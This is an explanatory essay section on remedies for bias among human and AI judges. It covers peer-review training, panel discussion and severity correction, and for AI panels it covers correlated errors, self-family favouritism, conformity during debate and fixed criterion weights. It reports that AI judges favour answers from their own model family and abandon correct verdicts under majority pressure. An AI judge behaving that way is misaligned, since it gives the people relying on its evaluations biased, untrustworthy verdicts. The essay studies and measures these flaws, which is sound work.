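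The cause is the rule that a paper with better criterion scores can't get a worse recommendation. Suppose rigour is the only criterion. One reviewer gives a paper 5.9 for rigour and recommends an 8. Two others each give another paper 6.0 for rigour and recommend a 6. The mapping can't give 5.9 a higher result than 6.0, and cutting the 8 to a 6 gives the smallest total gap. If the first reviewer had given 6.1 for rigour, the 8 would have stayed. Real forms usually allow only whole numbers, so a reviewer would have to change a score by a full point, but that could still change the paper's outcome.

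The example has only one criterion, so the problem comes from this method, not from combining criteria. Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative that fits a weighted sum to each reviewer and then combines the weights. It removes the jumps but loses consensus, and the IJCAI data suggest that reviewers' real rules aren't linear.

The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method to "identify reviews with significant commensuration bias", according to an overview by Nihar Shah, one of the method's inventors, quoted by Barceló and colleagues. Flagging a review is safer than replacing its score, because a chair can read the review before deciding whether its author had a good reason to depart from the common rule. The quotation doesn't include how many decisions changed.

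### Training raters

Organisations that test writing usually try to change their raters through training. In two studies from the 1990s, the language-testing researcher Sara Weigle found that training helped raters understand the criteria and made each rater more consistent, but didn't remove the differences between raters. Skar and Jølle (2017), in *Teachers as raters*, cite several later studies with similar results and one in which training may have improved agreement. They also note a common complaint that rater training is too short.

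Norway trained a panel of raters for much longer. Its government had dropped a national writing test because raters disagreed too much, and in 2010 it set up a permanent panel of teachers. The panel met seven times in its first two years and twice a year after that. Members heard lectures on the rating scales, studied sample texts and rated in changing pairs. In 2015, Skar and Jølle had eight members, who had served two to five years, rate the same 50 texts on six scales, including content, text structure and spelling.

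The reliability of a single rater was 0.61 in 2015, up from 0.46 in 2010, the panel's first year, but still below a common minimum of 0.70. Even this modest gain is uncertain, because the two figures came from different raters and texts, and the 2010 formula counts differences in severity as error while the 2015 formula ignores them. Averaging the scores of two raters in 2010 would have produced a similar gain, raising reliability to about 0.63 by the standard formula for independent raters.

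Even after this extensive training, the most lenient and most severe raters were still nearly half a point apart on a five-level scale. Five of the eight raters were unexpectedly harsh or lenient on at least one criterion. One was lenient on content and structure but harsh on spelling and punctuation. This unevenness, like that in Eckes's severity model, isn't the same as a difference in criterion weights, which the study couldn't measure because the raters gave no overall mark.

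In interviews, the raters still described different priorities. When asked for the hallmark of a good text, two chose structure, two chose communication, two chose content, and one declined to choose. Not all of them accepted the official standards either. One said that their own marks for sample texts sometimes differed from the official ones by two points.

Training therefore seems to reduce random error and may narrow differences in how severely raters score. There is little evidence that it leads raters to give each quality the same weight, though hardly any studies have measured those weights before and after training.

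### Discussion

Discussion produces much more agreement than training does. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels that assessed overlapping sets of real cancer research applications. As at the NIH, three members read each application closely and gave it preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and every member gave a final score.

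After discussion, the three reviewers' scores were closer together in every panel. The average gap between their highest and lowest scores fell from about 1.9 points to 0.9. But for applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. One application's averages in the four panels ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 before discussion and from 3.0 to 5.0 afterward.

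The evidence that discussion drives panels apart is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't bring them together. Panels discussed only applications with good preliminary scores, which kept the initial gaps between panels artificially small. A different measure of agreement between panels, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.231 to −0.052 after discussion. But the first figure includes applications the panels never discussed. Without them it was −0.012, so agreement was close to zero both before and after discussion. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels with the same 65 applications. Discussion didn't make those reviews more reliable either.

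The recordings suggest how panel members converge. Pier and colleagues found 71 moments when someone justified a score or challenged another person's. In one, three reviewers had each settled on a 4 when the chair said this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to a 5. Panels with more such challenges had more score changes (a correlation of 0.98), while reviewers' explanations of their own scores were not clearly related to score changes. There were only four panels, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

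The chair's remark was about what a 4 means, not about a new flaw or how much a quality should count. Talk like this mainly aligns how severely a panel's members score, and each panel settles on its own standard. Other parts of a discussion may well change panelists' perceptions or the weight they give each quality, but the study didn't separate these effects. Close agreement after discussion is not evidence that the panelists reached the same verdict independently.

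### Changing the form or the stages

Simplifying the review form seems to have little effect. Pina, Buljan and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 75,000 applications to the European Union's Marie Curie research programme, which had reduced its number of criteria and later moved its panel meetings online. Neither change had much effect on review outcomes. The study compared results over time and was not an experiment, and reviewers may have weighted the qualities of an application differently even though scores stayed stable.

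Splitting the review into stages can change which projects win even if no reviewer's weights change. A first stage that rejects every paper scoring below 6 for novelty eliminates Q before anyone considers its rigour, while the same cut-off for rigour eliminates P.

In an Austrian Science Fund programme for unusually original research, a jury first reads three-page outlines, mainly to judge their novelty, and outside reviewers then assess the full proposals for the outlines that pass. Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, had GPT-4 estimate how many words each of 140 reviews devoted to novelty, risk, scientific quality and the team. The topic with the most words scored 3 and the one with the fewest scored 0. Novelty averaged 2.26 in reviews of the outlines and about 1.3 in reviews of the full proposals, while scientific quality rose from 0.61 to about 2.2.

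Reviewers' attention clearly shifted in the way the fund intended. But the two stages had different reviewers, and a three-page outline contains few methods to discuss. The number of words is also a doubtful measure of weight. Kolarz and Machado had GPT-4 judge whether each review was positive about each quality, and compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones:

| Difference in the share of positive reviews | Outlines | Full proposals |
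|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Scientific quality | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Novelty separated winners from losers about equally well in both stages. If the weights had shifted as much as the word counts, it should have separated them much better in the first stage. However, a halo effect could have hidden a real shift.

A form can also make reviewers separate judgments they normally blend. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a trial of a form that separates judgments of risk and reward. Reviewers using the new form first list a project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimate its probability. They can't change these answers once they move on to the standard form, which asks for four criterion scores and an overall grade. The researchers multiply each value by its probability and add the results. A project with a 20% chance of an outcome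 worth 10 gets 2.0, the same as one certain to produce an outcome worth 2. If reviewers consistently give the riskier project a worse grade, they are averse to risk.

The plan was for 133 proposals, each with three reviewers using only the standard form and one also using the new form. The last reviewer to join always gets the new form, so an apparent effect of the form could be a difference between prompt and late reviewers. Because the totals are sums, a reviewer could inflate a project's score by splitting one benefit into two overlapping outcomes. The registration, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. Since both groups fill in the standard form, the trial's data could also show whether thinking about outcomes first changes how strongly each criterion predicts the overall grade. If it does, that would be direct evidence that a form can alter reviewers' weights.

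## Which panel remedies work for AI judges

Averaging the scores of several AI judges cancels out their individual biases but not a bias they all share. Suppose a developer wants rigour and novelty weighted at 0.50 each, but three judges give rigour weights of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, with the rest going to novelty. The panel's average weight on rigour is 0.75. The first judge is 0.05 below that average and the third is 0.05 above it, so those differences cancel out. The panel still overweights rigour by 0.25 because all three judges overweight it.

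average weight = intended weight + shared lean + average of the individual quirks

Adding more judges of the same kind shrinks only the last term. The table shows how several changes would affect the verdict on papers P and Q, which should tie.

| Change to the panel | Average weight on rigour | Q's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Thirty similar judges join | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| The judges discuss and all settle on 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
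| The developer adds two points to every score to correct for severity | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| One judge with a weight of 0.25 joins | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Three judges with a weight of 0.25 join | 0.50 | 0 |
| The developer sets the weights | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding one judge with the opposite priorities halves the error if the panel averages its scores. If the panel takes a majority vote, Q still wins by three votes to one. In either case, the developer has to know the panel's bias before choosing a judge to offset it.

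### How many votes a panel is worth

The best evidence that AI judges share errors comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the AlphaNLI dataset, they chose between two hypotheses. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

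Kohli then calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors correlated and converted the average into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

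To see how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, but independently of one another. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine AI judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten people (estimated) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy expected from independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
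| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent judges. It beat its best member only on MNLI, and that margin could easily be due to chance. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, lowering the effective votes on MNLI to 1.94.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of human answers, which assumes that people err independently on items of a given difficulty. Ten real annotators with the same training might share more errors than this method allows for. The "correct" answer was also that pool's majority answer, which favours people over AI judges.

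More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. One method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and another gives more weight to judges that were accurate on items with known answers. Across these datasets and a fourth, neither closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which uses the correlations to set the weights, closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

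These are errors on items with a majority answer, not departures from intended criterion weights. A panel could score well on effective votes and still have a shared lean, if its members misread different papers but all overvalue rigour. That lean would produce shared errors only on pairs like P and Q, and if such pairs are rare, it would barely affect the average correlation. The nine judges did show something resembling a shared lean on MNLI, where all of them were wrong on 51 items and about half of these mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily. They seem to share a threshold for contradiction that differs from most people's.

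Other panels give similar numbers. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same kind of task. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested judges against real outcomes instead of human opinion by having them predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on actual users. Sixteen votes were worth 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes, and differently configured judges agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the results.

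Asking the same model repeatedly improves a panel least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries from repeated votes by one model. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. Repeated votes by MiniMax models correlated at about 0.7, making five equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Juries of different models also fell short of what independent votes would achieve.

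A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues found that juries of smaller, diverse models did better than a single large judge on six datasets, and argued for using such juries instead. Kohli reconciles the two findings by noting that a jury easily beats its average member, as in Verga's comparison, but may not beat its best member.

One recent panel beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one. However, the researchers accepted the label from the program that generated the data whenever the panel agreed with it, and a human expert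 set the reference label only when the two disagreed. A later audit suggests that about 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong. Counting these errors would lower the panel's accuracy by about two points, which is most of its lead over the best judge, although the best judge's accuracy would change too.

### Judges that favour their own family

Related judges share, among other things, a preference for related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own answers.

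How much more often a judge favoured its own family's answers than other families' answers mostly reflected how good its family's answers were (the correlation was 0.95). By this measure of bias, Qwen had a strong bias of 16.0 percentage points and Yi had none, but Qwen's answers were also the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's answers won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both judges favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points. The average across all four judges was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), and adjusting for human judgments of quality didn't reduce the effect.

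The judges' preference for answers from models in their own family was linked to how predictable they found the text. On average, a judge gave tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Another factor, such as a style the family learned in training, may make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred, so this result doesn't show that predictability causes the preference.

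When one judge shared a model family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Favouritism does not explain all of these differences, because the judges were unstable. They reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, so replacing any judge would alter some outcomes.

Balancing a panel across model families works well against judges' bias toward their own family. In a panel of four, one related judge raises a family's win rate by about one to two points, but if every family has one, these advantages mostly cancel. If a second Qwen judge replaces the Yi judge, Qwen's advantage doubles to nearly four points and Yi's disappears.

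### Mixed backgrounds

A panel can mix models from different developers, much as the consultancy that Criscuolo and colleagues studied mixed engineers with different expertise. This helps, but less than the variety of developers suggests. In SynthAVE, the errors of judges from the same family correlated at 0.53 and those of judges from different families at 0.34. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. In Kohli's panel, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was much smaller (about 0.44 versus 0.39), and the three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60.

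Easier ways to vary a panel, such as changing a judge's random seed or persona, do less than using different models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 effective votes. Telling a judge to adopt a persona, such as an industry expert or a safety reviewer, is no substitute for different training. In *SLMJury* (2026), six personas moved the accuracy of one strong judge, Qwen3-14B, by only 0.08%. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B lost about ten points when told to be lenient, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers.

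Choosing varied models can also add poor judges to a panel. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) combined a Gemini, a GPT and a Llama model to rate chatbot conversations. Alone, Gemini gave exactly the reference rating 60.4% of the time, GPT 51.0% and Llama 19.4%. The panel did so 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone, though its overall scores were slightly closer to the reference.

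Mixing base models may help with criterion weights, because the training experiments found lasting differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. But both favoured communion over agency, so a panel of the two would moderate that preference without removing it. Similar training text and methods may produce other preferences that all the major families share.

Unlike the organisers of human panels, developers can measure in advance how much weight each judge gives to each quality, then pick judges from both sides of the target. Cao and colleagues found that judges' profiles are stable enough to make this practical. The method fails only when every available judge is on the same side of the target, and the developer then knows that the panel needs a different remedy.

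### Discussion and assigned roles

Early work favoured discussion among AI judges, but later tests are much less encouraging. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which models with different roles debate before giving a verdict, and reports that debate improved agreement with human judgments by roughly 10 to 16% over a single judge.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had six models score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries on a five-point scale. In the main condition, one copy of a model played a strict judge and another a lenient one. Over four rounds, each read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own, and the researchers averaged the final scores. The table shows the results for the essays, averaged over the six models:

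| Method | Average score | Typical error against human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – |
| One judge | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| Strict and lenient judges, with discussion | 2.90 | 0.94 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 |

After the strict and lenient judges talked, their joint score was well below the midpoint of their separate scores, so the lenient judge must have conceded more. Neutral judges avoided most of the damage but still did no better than one judge. Even when different models played the strict and lenient roles, no pair beat the best single judge. The main effect was on severity, much as one chair's remark made three NIH reviewers harsher. The study didn't measure criterion weights, though the judges' ranking of the essays also agreed less with the human ranking after the strict and lenient judges had talked.

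Discussion can strengthen other biases too. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed something that shouldn't affect a verdict, such as the order of two answers, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. When one model judged alone, 77% of its verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped. That fell to 70% after one round of debate with a copy of itself, and to 59% with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic. Results were similar when an answer was padded to make it longer, and further rounds of debate didn't restore consistency. Some of the drop may reflect instability rather than bias, because the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree, and any extra randomness makes verdicts less consistent. The biases had less effect when a separate model read several independent judgments before writing its own verdict.

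One reason discussion fails is conformity. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges in the minority were far more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority. In non-diverse panels of three, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone had a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In diverse panels the pattern reversed, with 18.7% giving up a right answer and 25.8% correcting a wrong one. Final accuracy was about 63% in the diverse panels and 50% in the others, although stronger members could explain some of that gap. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

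Discussion does better when one judge can point out something the others missed. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels assessed the written reasoning of AI models. In five of six panels, a moderated discussion beat pooling every juror's claims. A majority vote did badly because it discarded points that only one or two jurors had noticed. Yang and colleagues saw gains of up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But their program replaced unreadable answers with default verdicts without recording how often, so the gains may not come from the debate.

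These benefits arise because a judge that has missed a flaw can recognise it once another judge describes it. Giving rigour a weight of 0.75 is not an oversight of this kind, and if most of the panel agrees with that weight, discussion gives a judge no reason to change it. A minority judge at 0.25 would be under pressure to conform, and if it did, the panel's full lean towards rigour would return. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but the risk is a good reason to collect independent scores before any discussion and to keep them.

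### Severity correction

Correcting for severity carries over from human panels better than any other remedy, and AI judges need it more than human judges do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, two trained people scoring the same English essays differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of it.

The simplest correction is to have people score a sample of essays, calculate how far the judge's scores are above or below theirs on average, and subtract that difference from the judge's later scores. On the Brazilian exam, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with ten essays and 160 with a hundred. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which can't be removed by subtracting the same amount from every score.

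The effect was larger at a pass mark of 600. Before correction, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter. A constant correction also can't fix a judge that is generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, a pattern that appeared clearly on two of the four English essay sets.

Unlike a person, an AI judge can suddenly become stricter or more lenient when its developer releases a new version. Scores on the Brazilian exam dropped by 133 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Developers can check for this by having each new version rescore the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study with high probability, but detecting the smallest change took about a hundred.

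Researchers have also begun to study AI judges with the Rasch models that Eckes used for human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies them to ratings of summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies them to ratings of hate speech, where a severe rater has a high threshold for calling a comment hateful. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard version assumes all raters are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic.

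Severity also has to be measured again for each task. Eleven of the twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays more harshly than humans did, but the language model in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) was more lenient than every human rater.

None of this affects a lean towards rigour, because severity doesn't change how a judge ranks P and Q. A standard Rasch model has no term for how much a criterion counts in an overall verdict, so a panel that leans towards rigour can still pass a severity audit.

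### Training on a rubric

For an AI judge, the closest equivalent of rater training is a prompt that includes worked examples. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with a judge that checked university students' answers to chemistry questions against 27 yes-or-no criteria. With five examples, its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. It corrected 54 earlier mistakes but got 32 decisions wrong that it had previously got right. The gain is less certain than it would be with 819 independent decisions, because many of them concern different criteria applied to the same answer.

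The benefit did not appear in every case. On the chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered exact accuracy by 2.7 points for the GPT judge and 0.6 for the Gemini judge, but raised it by 2.1 for the Llama judge. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance could explain differences of this size.

Full training can do more. Other researchers fine-tuned an earlier, much smaller model on graded examples, and it reached 86.8% on the chemistry answers. But that model was trained on only one exam, and fine-tuned judges often do poorly on work unlike their training data.

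All of these gains are in recognising whether an answer meets a criterion. There is no good evidence that examples or rubrics also teach a judge how much each criterion should count. Rubrics didn't do so reliably in Cao and colleagues' audit, and Norway's raters still described different priorities after years of training. Setting the intended weights directly is more reliable than hoping a judge will infer them.

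### Common weights and separate judges for each criterion

An AI panel can use the same weights for every judge more easily than a human panel can. Each judge scores novelty and rigour separately, and a formula combines the scores. Cao and colleagues' reweighting works this way, though they tested it on individual judges, not on a panel.

Strategic scoring is a concern with human reviewers, but it should be less of a problem with an AI judge that scores one criterion at a time, without seeing the other scores or the formula that combines them. The weights in that formula still have to come from outside the panel, because a rule learned from the panel's own verdicts, like the common mapping for conference reviews, would preserve the bias its judges share.

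Separate calls also reduce the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, asking about each criterion in its own call roughly halved the unexplained correlation between a judge's criterion scores, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory and used inexpensive models, but the remedy is simple and requires only more calls. A panel needs one call for each judge on each criterion, so five judges and six criteria take 30 calls per paper.

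Scoring each quality separately and combining the scores with fixed weights is the only remedy here that removes a lean that judges share in how they prioritize qualities without needing a judge who leans the other way. A rule like the one at AAAI 2013 could also replace the weighted sum.

But equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the judges avoid extreme scores on rigour but not on novelty, Q's lead on rigour shrinks and P wins, as it did when an assistant played down faults in the methods. A developer should compare how widely each judge spreads its scores, ideally on papers of known quality, and rescale the scores before applying the weights.

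The formula also cannot correct errors that all the judges make in perceiving a criterion. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, one judge recognised 70% of responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. If every judge on a panel misses an overstated claim, as Chen and colleagues' judges often did, the paper gets a high score for rigour, and giving rigour more weight makes the mistake worse. Testing the judges on papers with planted faults would reveal these shared errors.
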